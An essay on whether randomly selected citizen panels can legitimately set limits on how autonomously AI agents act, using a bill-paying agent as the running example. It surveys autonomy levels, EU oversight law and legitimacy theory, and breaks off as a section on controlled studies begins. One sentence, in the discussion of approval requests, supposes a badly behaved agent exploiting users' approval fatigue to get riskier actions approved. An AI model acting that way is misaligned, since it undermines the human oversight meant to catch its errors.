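# Can deliberative citizen panels legitimately set limits on AI agent autonomy?

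## Citizen panels, AI agents and what setting a limit means

A deliberative citizen panel is a group of people, drawn by lottery from the public, who learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgment. Political scientists usually call this a deliberative mini-public. Governments have put questions about abortion, same-sex marriage, climate policy and town planning to such panels. An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions for a person or an organisation, such as sending a message or making a payment, whereas a plain chatbot would only draft the text. An agent that acts without asking saves its user time, but it can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Someone therefore has to decide what it may do alone and when a human must approve, watch or be able to step in. Companies and lawmakers currently make these decisions. Whether a citizen panel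 could legitimately make them, or share in making them, depends partly on how panels work and what there is to limit, and a great deal on what "legitimately" means.

### How a panel runs

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, trace the idea of decisions by randomly chosen citizens back to Athens and date its revival to the 2010s. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had 733 cases in its database by October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. A newer paper from the same non-profit, which promotes such bodies, puts the worldwide total above 1,000: DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*

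The authority or company that wants a panel first writes its mandate, which sets out the question and the powers and promises attached to the answer. Organisers then invite a large random sample of the population, often by post. Most people ignore the invitation. From those who volunteer, organisers draw the panel by a stratified lottery, which matches it to the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region, though low response rates still leave some bias. Scholars call the use of lotteries to fill public roles sortition. Members commonly receive a payment and their expenses, since otherwise the panel would lose people who cannot afford to give up a weekend.

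The members then get a briefing, which should set out the options and the arguments and drawbacks on each side. Organisers often ask a group of advisers with opposing views to check it for balance. A briefing on AI agents that described only the time they save, or only the frauds they might fall for, would bias members before the discussion began. Members question experts and advocates in person or by video, and they usually work out their questions together beforehand so that the experts address what the members want to know. Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where a trained facilitator (or, recently, sometimes software) keeps confident members from dominating. At the end, the members fill in a survey or vote.

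What a panel produces depends on its format. In a deliberative poll, organisers usually survey several hundred members before the briefing and again after the discussion. They often give the same surveys to a control group of comparable people who do not deliberate. If the members' views change and the control group's do not, the cause was probably the briefing and discussion rather than that month's news. The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the method, directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs many of these polls. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced a poll on AI agents for autumn 2025, with the companies Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

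A citizens' assembly is smaller, usually 40 to 150 people, and takes longer, several days or weekends. Its members write recommendations and vote on them. A citizens' jury does much the same with 12 to 30 people in less time. DemocracyNext points out that the name can depend on the country as much as on the size. Some places have set up a standing assembly, a permanent body whose members rotate.

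The difference between polling and drafting matters more than the difference in numbers. In a deliberative poll, the organisers write the answer options, so the result can show how many members would want an agent to ask before spending over 100 euros, but members cannot propose a rule that isn't on the questionnaire. An assembly can propose one, though it may also produce a vague compromise that an engineer would struggle to turn into a setting. DemocracyNext says deliberation requires people to give reasons, listen to each other with respect, and reach a shared decision. Taken strictly, these requirements would exclude deliberative polls, where members answer the final survey alone and don't have to agree. Most scholars count the polls anyway, which seems right, but a poll gives a regulator the percentage of informed individuals who favour an option, while an assembly gives it a text that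 the group has negotiated.

### What an agent's autonomy is

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system, including at least one AI model, that operates in some environment and takes actions there. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. A weak agent designed to run all day unattended therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each step. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends on the tools an agent has, so an agent with only a calculator has little agency however long it runs unsupervised. One can therefore restrain an agent either by taking away its tools or by making it involve somebody before it uses them.

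They set out five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions but waits for approval | Direct the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own part | Edit the plan, and take over the agent's work at any time |
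| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and stops to ask for preferences and expertise | Comment, request changes, pause the work |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs consent | Say in advance what needs approval, then approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and finds its own way round obstacles | Read the activity log, and use an emergency off-switch |

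To show that the levels do not depend on how clever the model is, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same throughout. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches, while the agent suggests queries and summarises the findings. At level 2, they divide the work. At level 3, the user is a consultant, and the agent asks what sort of report they would like. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent has already picked a format and asks them to approve it. At level 5, the agent simply delivers the report.

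*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several other scales, including one that runs from a system that can carry out a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. An agent that only paid bills would sit near the bottom of that scale, even if it never asked anyone before paying. The user's role is a better measure for deciding when a human must be involved. Others have begun to use it too. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels based on the user's role, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that this kind of scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

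The scheme is still a proposal, supported by sketches rather than trials with users, and its test partly measures skill, which the scheme set out to keep separate from autonomy. Evaluators would first run an agent with no human help, then add help until it passed some threshold of success, and set its level by how much help it needed. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything would fail the first run and be rated at a lower level than its designers gave it. Anyone limiting an agent needs to know what it will do without being asked, regardless of how well it does it.

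### An agent that pays the household bills

Suppose a family gives an agent access to its email and its current account and tells it to pay the bills. The agent reads the invoices, checks them against earlier ones and sends the money. Such a product is plausible, since Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab expects agents to carry out a great many transactions for their users in the near term. That expectation is presumably why a payments company joined the lab's forum. At least four limits on this agent are possible.

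- The agent asks before every payment.
- It asks only above a certain sum.
- It pays whatever it judges to be due and reports afterwards.
- It pays, and the family has a right to undo the payment within some period.

An agent that asks for approval only above a set sum is a clear case of level 4, since the user says in advance which actions need approval. An agent that acts and then reports is at or near level 5. An agent that asks before every payment could belong to several levels, depending on who decides which bills to consider. The right to undo does not fit the scale, because the scale describes the user's involvement while the agent works and an undo comes afterwards. It also depends on the bank's ability to get the money back.

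The four also don't run neatly from safe to risky. Asking every time may be less cautious than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve requests without checking them, and that a badly behaved agent could exploit this to win approval for riskier actions. Kyi and colleagues describe a similar problem with cookie banners, where people who meet constant requests for consent grow numb to them and click without reading. A family that has approved forty correct bills will probably approve a fake forty-first. A rule that interrupted them only twice a year might protect them better, if somebody could choose the right two occasions.

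Setting a limit means deciding how much autonomy an agent may have for a given kind of action and what oversight requirement applies, including who must be able to approve, monitor, stop or reverse what the agent does. It also means deciding whom the limit binds. A family can choose its own threshold, which may be enough for its own gas bill. A company can set the default threshold for all its customers, many of whom will never change it. A legislature can set a ceiling that no customer or company may raise. A panel might contribute to any of these decisions, but it has the strongest claim to be heard when the limit applies to people who did not choose it.

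### Who sets the limits now

Companies set most of these limits, through product settings and written policies on how their models should behave. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. Under the draft, human control ranks above finishing the task, and a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026).

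Microsoft put the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* out for public consultation, according to the website that carries it. A consultation is a form of public input, but unlike a panel, it collects views only from people who choose to write in. They tend to have a job or a cause in the field, and nobody briefs them or makes them listen to each other. The company then decides what to keep. The code also covers only Microsoft's models, so a customer who disliked its limits could switch to a competitor's agent with looser ones to handle the household bills.

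Lawmakers set limits too. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A level 5 agent that gives people only a log and an off-switch would have trouble meeting the duty to let them reverse its output, although the article qualifies that duty with the words "as appropriate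 and proportionate".

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an EU amending law of July 2026, set the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, records that the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, by October 2026.

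Even then, the article will probably not apply to the family's agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Annex III does not list paying a household's bills, so the agent's maker and user will still set its limits, under whatever payment and consumer law already covers them. Where the article does apply, it requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That wording is sensible, but somebody still has to make the hard decision about what is commensurate, such as whether a hospital's agent may reorder drugs without being asked or only draft the order.

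Feng and colleagues suggest a way to police such limits. A third party, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and would have to renew the certificate when the tools or the setting changed. Testers can establish that an agent behaves as an approver's agent should, but they cannot determine by testing it whether that behaviour is good enough for paying a pensioner's heating bill.

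### What makes such a decision legitimate

A decision is legitimate, roughly, when the people subject to it have good reason to accept it even though some of them would have chosen otherwise. Political scientists look for those reasons in who had a say (input legitimacy), how fairly the deciders acted (process legitimacy) and how good the results are (output legitimacy). Fritz Scharpf popularized the contrast between input and output in his work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later added process, which she called throughput.

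Suppose a panel of 100 people recommends that bill-paying agents ask the user before paying more than 100 euros. On input, everybody on the organisers' list had some chance of an invitation, which is more than a company's product team can offer, but only 100 people took part and nobody elected them. On process, it matters a great deal who wrote the briefing, and it counts seriously against the result if the agent's seller did. On output, the rule has to stop enough bad payments to justify the interruptions, and whether it does may not be clear for a year or two. A company acting alone might pick a better threshold because it has the data on errors and fraud. It would then do well on output and badly on input, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. DemocracyNext notes that some advocates of panels stress the better-reasoned conclusions of diverse, informed groups, while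 others stress the voice that panels give to citizens who would otherwise be absent.

All of that concerns whether people ought to accept the decision. Researchers use surveys to study perceived legitimacy, which is whether people do accept it. The public might accept a panel because nobody found out that its organisers had rigged the briefing, or reject a scrupulous one because nobody had heard of it. A survey therefore cannot show that a panel deserves authority. Perceived legitimacy still matters, because people work around rules they regard as an imposition. A family that resents the 100-euro limit, for example, can split a payment in two.

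### Four powers a panel might hold

How much legitimacy a panel needs depends on what its answer can do, and "giving citizens a say" covers at least four arrangements.

A panel with the power to inform tells decision-makers what people think after learning about the question, and the decision-makers need not reply. Deliberative polls for companies normally work this way. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab presented its industry forum partly as a way to help companies anticipate what users want from agents. If the panel wants agents to ask before spending more than 100 euros, the company may still release one that does not.

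An advisory panel makes recommendations to a particular body, which has agreed to consider them and usually to respond. The body can still reject them. Most citizens' assemblies work this way, and the extent to which those in power adopt a panel's recommendations is called uptake.

Panels are much less often given the power to set a default that others must justify leaving. The 100-euro rule would take effect unless the company or regulator published its reasons for departing from it. There might also be a deadline for doing so, and a body that could judge the reasons inadequate. Corporate governance codes have long used a similar device, called "comply or explain". Officials still make the final decision, but if they delay or don't respond, the panel's rule takes effect, whereas under an advisory mandate it would not. This arrangement gives the panel little power if any reason is accepted.

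A panel with binding power makes the decision itself, and its rule holds until a court strikes it down, the legislature changes the law or another panel revises it. The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues imagine come close to this, since a representative group would decide on data collection for everyone affected, instead of each person clicking to consent. DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in which between 55 and 71 per cent thought governments should be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. The question was about assemblies in general, though, and people may feel differently about one that has just decided against them.

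Who grants a panel its power matters as much as what that power is called. A legislature can make a panel's limit binding on every agent sold in the country. A company can promise to follow the panel's limits only for its own products, and it can withdraw that promise as soon as a limit would be expensive to follow, unless the promise is in a contract or the company's articles of association.

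## Arguments for and against giving a random sample of citizens authority

A panel that only informs a company needs little justification for its authority, because the company can ignore the panel. But once a panel sets a default or a binding rule, millions of people who never saw its briefing have to live with what a hundred people decided, and they are entitled to a justification.

Citizens may not be the right people to set limits on AI agents, since others study fraud, software and ethics for a living. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) calls it "epistocratic" to let experts choose an AI system's rules and "democratic" to let the affected people choose them. Its case for taking the democratic side seriously starts from uncertainty about which rules are right. Anyone who could prove that a rule was right could justify imposing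 it with the proof. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers at all. Whoever sets the rule therefore imposes it on people with decent grounds for rejecting it. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to make up for the missing proof by giving everyone affected a say.

Experts could reply that they have a method for deciding when moral views conflict. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one: score each option under each moral view, weight the scores by how likely each view is to be right, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose an ethicist is 70 per cent confident that saving people's time matters most and 30 per cent confident that control over one's own money does. On the first view, an agent that asks before paying scores 2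 and one that acts alone scores 6. On the second, the scores are 10 and 0. Asking wins by 4.4 to 4.2, but if the ethicist's confidence in the first view rises to 75 per cent, acting alone wins by 4.5 to 4. Nobody can prove which percentage is right, and a family could reasonably ask why the ethicist's figure should decide what an agent may do with its current account. Fraud analysts, however, can estimate how many fake invoices a 100-euro threshold would stop, and a vote wouldn't improve that estimate.

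### What the public would think if it knew more

Fishkin argues for listening to a panel because its members' final opinions are what the public would think under good conditions. He reasons that a random sample starts out with the same spread of opinion as the whole public, and that a balanced briefing and a fair discussion then change the members' minds much as they would have changed anyone's. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, quotes his claim that deliberative polling "has a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people".

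A random panel has to be large to be a reliable guide to what the public would decide. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would, on reflection, want agents to ask before spending over 100 euros. A perfectly random panel of 51 would still vote the other way about a quarter of the time, compared with about 1 per cent of the time for a sample of 500. A panel's conclusions also depend on its briefing, so they reflect only what the public would think after hearing the same material and experts. Another equally fair briefing might have led the members to a different conclusion, so there may be no single view that the public would reach on reflection.

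The case for giving panels authority also assumes that informed opinion should count for more than what people think now. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, challenges this premise with a dilemma. Supporters value panels both as a mirror of the people and as a filter that improves raw opinion. If people should obey a panel because filtered opinion is better, then experts might filter better still, and it is hard to explain why the unfiltered public should vote in elections. If they should obey it because it mirrors the people, the filter undermines that reason, because members who have studied for a weekend no longer think as everybody else does. Fishkin himself, in a passage Lafont quotes, accepts that the exercise "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched". She says that a panel that spoke for the people against what they actually think would be a usurper.

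A supporter can respond to the dilemma by saying that a panel is worth obeying because it does fairly well on both counts, even if some other body does better on each. People choose doctors and builders that way. The charge of usurpation is also weaker on questions where few people have an opinion for the panel to override. Most adults had views on abortion before any assembly met, but far fewer have a view on whether a hospital's AI agent should reorder drugs without being asked.

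Lafont would inform the public and let it form its own opinion. She makes this argument against the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wanted a commission that included representatives of the public to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit one horrific crime to win votes for harsher punishment. Lafont thinks Europeans are safe from a campaign to restore the death penalty because an overwhelming majority settled the question for themselves, and that a panel that bypassed them would have left the issue open to manipulation and backlash. Her argument is persuasive about punishment, which societies have debated for centuries. It is less useful for AI agents, because they change every few months and someone will be choosing their defaults while the public makes up its mind.

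### Equal chances and different minds

In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for panels partly on grounds of equality. Elections favour people with money, confidence and connections, whereas under a lottery "every citizen has exactly the same chance of being chosen" (Landemore, quoted in Aytac, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*).

Everyone has an equal chance of serving on a panel, but that chance is tiny. In a country of 50 million adults, a panel of 100 gives each of them one chance in 500,000. Even if the country ran a hundred such panels a year, only about one adult in eighty would serve in sixty years. A single vote has a tiny effect too, but everybody gets to cast one. An equal chance also isn't enough to justify a panel's authority, since a country that picked a dictator by lottery would give everyone the same chance. If there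 is some other reason to have a panel, though, equal chances are a good reason to choose its members by lot.

Landemore's other argument is that diverse groups solve problems better. It draws on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004. In the theorem, people search for the best solution to a hard problem, each using their own way of finding improvements until they get stuck. Hong and Page assume that no one person always finds the best solution, but that wherever the search gets stuck short of it, somebody in the population can see an improvement. If the population is large enough, the top performers will be near-copies of one another and will get stuck in the same places. A sufficiently large random group will beat them because it will contain people who get stuck in different places and can improve on each other's solutions.

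A randomly selected panel might notice problems with AI agents that engineers miss. A team of payment engineers may think hard about stolen passwords but never about the widow whose bills still arrive in her husband's name, or the tenant whose balance reaches zero on the 28th of every month. The panel would probably include someone who has been in the tenant's position.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has very little content, because its assumptions practically contain its conclusion. Even if the theorem is accepted, it doesn't fully apply to panels, because it requires the searchers to agree on which of two solutions is better. People choosing a spending threshold don't agree on that, since some care more about convenience and others about control. The theorem also concerns different ways of solving problems, which a panel balanced by age, sex and region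 may not contain. Lafont adds that if good answers were the whole aim, one might do better by adding some foreigners or excluding people with a stake in the outcome. It would be "extraordinarily serendipitous", she writes, if copying the population always gave the best result. Diversity is therefore a fair argument for using a panel to find the cases that a rule must cover, but a poor argument for letting it settle the trade-off between convenience and control.

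Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem supports giving a panel authority if each member is more likely than not to be right and the members judge independently. Under those conditions, the majority becomes almost certainly right as the number of members grows. With 51 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 7 per cent if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although theorists have found weaker ones that real voters may satisfy. Panel members all read the same briefing, so one misleading page can push them all the same way.

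The theorem applies to experts too. If eleven specialists are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 92 per cent of the time, nearly the same as for the 51 citizens. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, and doubt about whether it has one was a reason for turning to the public.

### Trusting a panel one did not sit on

The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012 that people could treat a panel as a trusted proxy on public questions they don't have time to study. A citizen facing a referendum on AI agents, for example, could vote as the panel recommended without reading its reasons. The proposal depends on the citizen believing that the members are ordinary people with no career or money at stake, and that they studied the matter and concluded roughly what the citizen would have.

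Lafont finds the belief about motives plausible but rejects the belief about conclusions. If a panel splits 60 to 40, the minority heard the same experts as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion, and an outsider may well have agreed with the minority. She could read the arguments to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgment instead of the panel's. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont calls what such a panel requires of everyone else "blind deference", a phrase her critics interpreted in several ways.

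Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. Deference is informationally blind when a person knows nothing about the issue, reflectively blind when she has no reason of any kind for choosing whom to follow, and politically blind when she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. Lafont objects to the third kind. Someone who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is deferring blindly in this sense, but someone who knows nothing about payment fraud and follows a consumer group whose values she shares is not.

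Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, replied that deference to a body isn't blind if citizens authorise it and can withdraw that authority. Lafont answers that people who appoint a dictator don't live in a democracy merely because they may change their minds later. The comparison is unfair to a panel that decides one question and can't enforce its decision, since a dictator decides everything and can prevent his own removal, while a legislature could repeal a panel's spending limit for AI agents the following week. Lafont is right, though, that the power to revoke a decision gives citizens no reason to expect that they will agree with it.

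The political philosopher Robert Goodin found a weaker point in Lafont's argument. He imagined a citizen who accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it maximises how often each person gets her way. Lafont concedes that this citizen does not defer blindly, which seems to weaken her argument more than she admits. If 60 per cent of people would, after study, want agents to ask permission before spending more than 100 euros, an outsider who doesn't know what she would conclude has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with them. She has the same chance of agreeing with a panel that is large and random enough to find that majority. This gives her some reason to expect to agree with the panel, and by Lafont's definition any reason at all is enough to make deference not blind. Lafont's claim that outsiders have no more reason to identify with a panel's majority than with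 its minority is therefore wrong for people who know nothing about how they differ from the average.

Lafont's objection is right for people who know that they differ from the majority. A migrant who sends most of his wages abroad, or a blind shopper who relies on an agent for every purchase, may have good reason to expect to be outvoted. The objection therefore remains a warning about minorities whom the same majority will outvote repeatedly. These minorities also lose votes in legislatures, but there they can at least bargain with a party that needs their support.

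André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, two political scientists, suggest that people should look harder at a panel's reasons when the panel contradicts their own view or when its majority is thin, such as 52 per cent. Lafont agrees, and says that people who do this aren't deferring blindly. Organisers can help by publishing the vote and the minority's reasons. They could also require a large majority before a rule binds anyone, since a vote of 85 to 15 gives an outsider much better grounds for expecting to agree with the panel than a vote of 52 to 48 does.

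*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the sortition advocates' blog Equality by Lot, proposes pairing a randomly chosen legislative chamber with an elected one, so that the public can examine a proposal before it becomes law. Lafont's objection is about values, not secrecy, so public scrutiny alone doesn't answer it. The elected chamber's veto comes closer, because voters chose its members partly for their values.

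Lafont herself wants panels to be used in public argument. If an informed sample comes to side with a minority, the minority has strong evidence to put to everyone else. Blind shoppers could cite a panel that favoured giving agents more freedom once it understood how constant approval requests burden them. This use is valuable, but the company's default stays in place until somebody wins the argument.

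### Nobody elected them

Panel members have no mandate from voters, and voters can't dismiss them for a bad decision. An elected politician who let AI agents empty people's bank accounts would risk losing the next election.

Aytac proposes binding boards of 51 randomly chosen citizens to govern the recommendation algorithms of the largest online platforms. He argues that members have less reason to please donors or build a career because they cannot stand for re-election, and that money and lobbying have much less influence on a lottery than on a campaign. Instead of elections, he relies on public hearings, a duty to justify decisions, limited court review, and annual replacement of a third of the members.

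These devices make a board answer for its decisions but don't allow its members to be removed. That may be enough for a single rule, since removing members matters less if a legislature can repeal the rule. A lottery keeps lobbyists from influencing who is selected, but not from lobbying the members afterwards. A giant company would have a strong incentive to lobby fifty-one named people with three-year terms and a veto over its products. A panel that met for two weekends would be harder to lobby, but its members would know less and rely more on whoever wrote the briefing.

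Supporters often compare these panels to criminal juries, which are also unelected. But a jury applies the legislature's laws to one defendant at a time. A panel that writes a general rule for every AI agent in the country does something closer to legislating, so the comparison isn't enough to justify its authority.

A warrant could come from a statute or referendum that sets up the panel and states its powers. This would partly answer what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. If a democratic procedure is supposed to justify the rules, something has to justify the procedure, and reasonable people may object to a lottery or to simple majority voting. A statute doesn't solve the problem, because the authority of the legislature that passed it also needs justifying, but it does mean that the panel needs no more justification than the rest of the legal system.

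A panel whose members disagree deeply may agree on very little. It could endorse the rule that "agents must respect their users" but leave open whether an agent may cancel an insurance policy. An engineer would then have to decide such cases, and the public would again be subject to a rule it hadn't chosen.

### When an agent acts across borders

Suppose a company in California builds a shopping agent, and a customer in Belgium uses it to buy from a small craft shop in Nairobi. The agent haggles, cancels orders and demands refunds without anyone's approval. Before a citizen panel can decide when a human must approve a cancellation, its organisers have to know which population to draw its members from.

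According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle's great attraction is that it clearly includes the shopkeeper, who is harmed by a careless cancellation. But it also includes her supplier, her competitors and perhaps their employees. Nobody can list the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends partly on what the panel decides. Goodin concluded in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

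The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say to those who must obey the rule, usually because a state will enforce it against them. If Belgium adopts the limit, Belgian residents and firms are subject to it, and the lottery can use the Belgian population register. Lafont prefers this principle and argues that democratic theory can look beyond the state without switching to the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle fits the reason for wanting democratic approval, which is that people need a justification for being forced to do something. But it gives the shopkeeper no vote, even though the rule may matter more to her than to any Belgian.

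When a company sets the limit, it isn't clear that anyone is subject to it. Steingrüber and Baum discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that nobody has coerced its owner if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, she may have a real complaint against the people who wrote its rules. On their account, a company's default becomes something like a law as its agent becomes hard to avoid. They propose ensuring that people can always choose between agents with different rules.

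That remedy doesn't help the shopkeeper, because the customer chooses the agent. Competition could make things worse for her if customers prefer whichever agent haggles hardest. The case for public limits is therefore stronger for actions that affect outsiders than for those that affect only an agent's owner.

One alternative to a national panel is a global one. An opinion article in Fortune (2023) proposed a global AI body that would include former members of citizens' assemblies and be balanced between the global North and South. A panel drawn by lottery from the world's whole population would meet the all-affected principle better than any national body. It would also give more than a third of the seats to India and China and, on a panel of a thousand, one or two to Belgium. Belgians might ask why the panel's rules should bind them, and there is no world legislature to justify or repeal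 those rules.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, doubts that any single global arrangement would win recognition everywhere. He suggests that national or municipal bodies write a base set of rules for a widely used model, and that other places add their own. In the Nairobi case, it would make sense to let people subject to the rule vote on it and to hear from others it affects. A Belgian panel could take evidence from foreign sellers and publish its answer to them. Kenya could set its own conditions for agents that deal with Kenyan shops. The shopkeeper would then be heard on Belgium's rule and possibly have a vote on Kenya's.

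### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that inspire the call. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

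His doubt about legitimacy has force for ordinary products such as kettles, but less when people can't avoid an agent or when the agent acts on strangers. How much a panel would duplicate other rules depends on its subject. A panel on AI that scores exams would overlap with the AI Act's coming rules on human oversight, while one on bill-paying agents would overlap mainly with payment and consumer law. The objection about resources applies more to mass participation, which takes a great deal of time and favours people who have it to spare, than to a paid panel of a hundred, which takes much less. The objection that a panel is the wrong response is harder to answer. If a welfare office's agent wrongly stops people's benefits, they need an appeal and their money back, and a panel could only recommend a better rule for next year.

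Himmelreich mainly objects to broad and direct participation, whereas a panel asks few people about few decisions. A panel that advised a regulator might even count as the kind of administrative reform he wants. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, although they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

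A different criticism comes from people who want more democracy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Hahrie Han and a co-author complain that discussions of AI treat democracy as little more than deliberation and random selection. In a separate post, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the co-author writes that many people in AI would prefer democracy without the politics. Han and the co-author instead favor lasting groups, such as unions, churches and patients' associations, which have their own interests and bargain over them for years. Their example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families fought over for a decade before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept.

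This criticism points to a real weakness. Once a panel disbands, there may be nobody left to defend its rule when an industry group asks for it to be relaxed. Organised groups last longer, but they also leave people out, and users of a new kind of agent may not have an association yet. The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. For example, consumer groups, disability organisations and small traders can give evidence to a panel and then campaign for its result.

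### Compared with the people who decide now

A panel only has to be better, for at least some decisions, than the company staff, regulators and legislators who would otherwise set the limit.

Company staff have the data on errors and fraud and can change a setting overnight, but they work for the firm that profits when an agent does more on its own, and no voter appointed them. Abiri grants that procedures such as those of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, can make a company's rulings less arbitrary. But such procedures can't justify the company holding that power in the first place. Compared with staff acting alone, even a middling panel has a good claim to authority, because although it is also unelected, it resembles the public far more and has less to gain from the decision.

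It is harder to argue for panels over regulators, because regulators get their powers from statute, usually have to publish reasons, and can be overruled by courts. However, few regulators live like the people they regulate for, and Lafont herself accepts that a panel is more representative than experts or bureaucrats are. Regulators also have no special knowledge of how many interruptions are worth one prevented fraud, and could reasonably ask a panel.

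Legislatures have the strongest claim to authority, since voters authorise their members and can remove them. But people choose a party for its views on tax or health care, hardly ever for its position on shopping agents, so they may defer to a legislator on this subject almost as blindly as they would to a panel. Aytac distrusts elected governments for another reason. He says that letting politicians control the algorithms that decide what political news people see would be like letting a defendant choose the jury. This is a strong argument about agents that summarise the news or file complaints against officials, but it has little force for agents that deal with gas bills, where ministers have no such stake.

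These comparisons support a panel that limits companies' discretion or advises a regulator much more strongly than one that overrides a legislature. Abiri supports a similar arrangement for different reasons. He treats legitimacy as whether people recognise power as rightful, and argues that rules for AI should come from institutions that a country already regards as entitled to make them. He thinks a panel can help if its membership is credibly representative, its materials and proceedings are open to review, and the institution that receives its answer must either adopt it or justify departing from it. These conditions predict whether people will accept a panel's role, which is different from whether it deserves acceptance, but they also meet several of the objections above. Open materials let outsiders check whether they would have agreed, and an accountable institution still makes the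 final decision.

Steingrüber and Baum also favour a mixture, and suggest dividing the work between citizens and experts by task. For instance, citizens might list the considerations that matter, and experts might add any they missed. For the bill-paying agent, fraud analysts could estimate how many fake invoices each threshold would stop and how often the agent would have to interrupt the user. The panel could decide how many interruptions a prevented fraud is worth, and the regulator would have to adopt the resulting threshold or publish a reason for choosing another.

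## Controlled studies of how deliberation changes people's views

A regulator might ask a panel how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one fraud. It wants the answer people give after studying the question, which is more useful than an ordinary opinion poll only if studying changes people's views for good reasons. Experiments can measure how much views change fairly well, but they are much worse at explaining why.

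### What a control group can establish

Suppose 500 people take part in a deliberative poll on whether AI agents should ask permission before paying more than 100 euros. Before the briefing 40 per cent say yes, and after the discussion 55 per cent do. The organisers put the same question, on the same dates, to 500 comparable people who don't take part. Support among these controls rises from 40 to 44 per cent, perhaps because of a news story that week about an agent that emptied somebody's account. The participants saw the news too, so 4 points of their 15-point rise probably didn't come from taking part. The remaining 11 points are the estimated effect of taking part.

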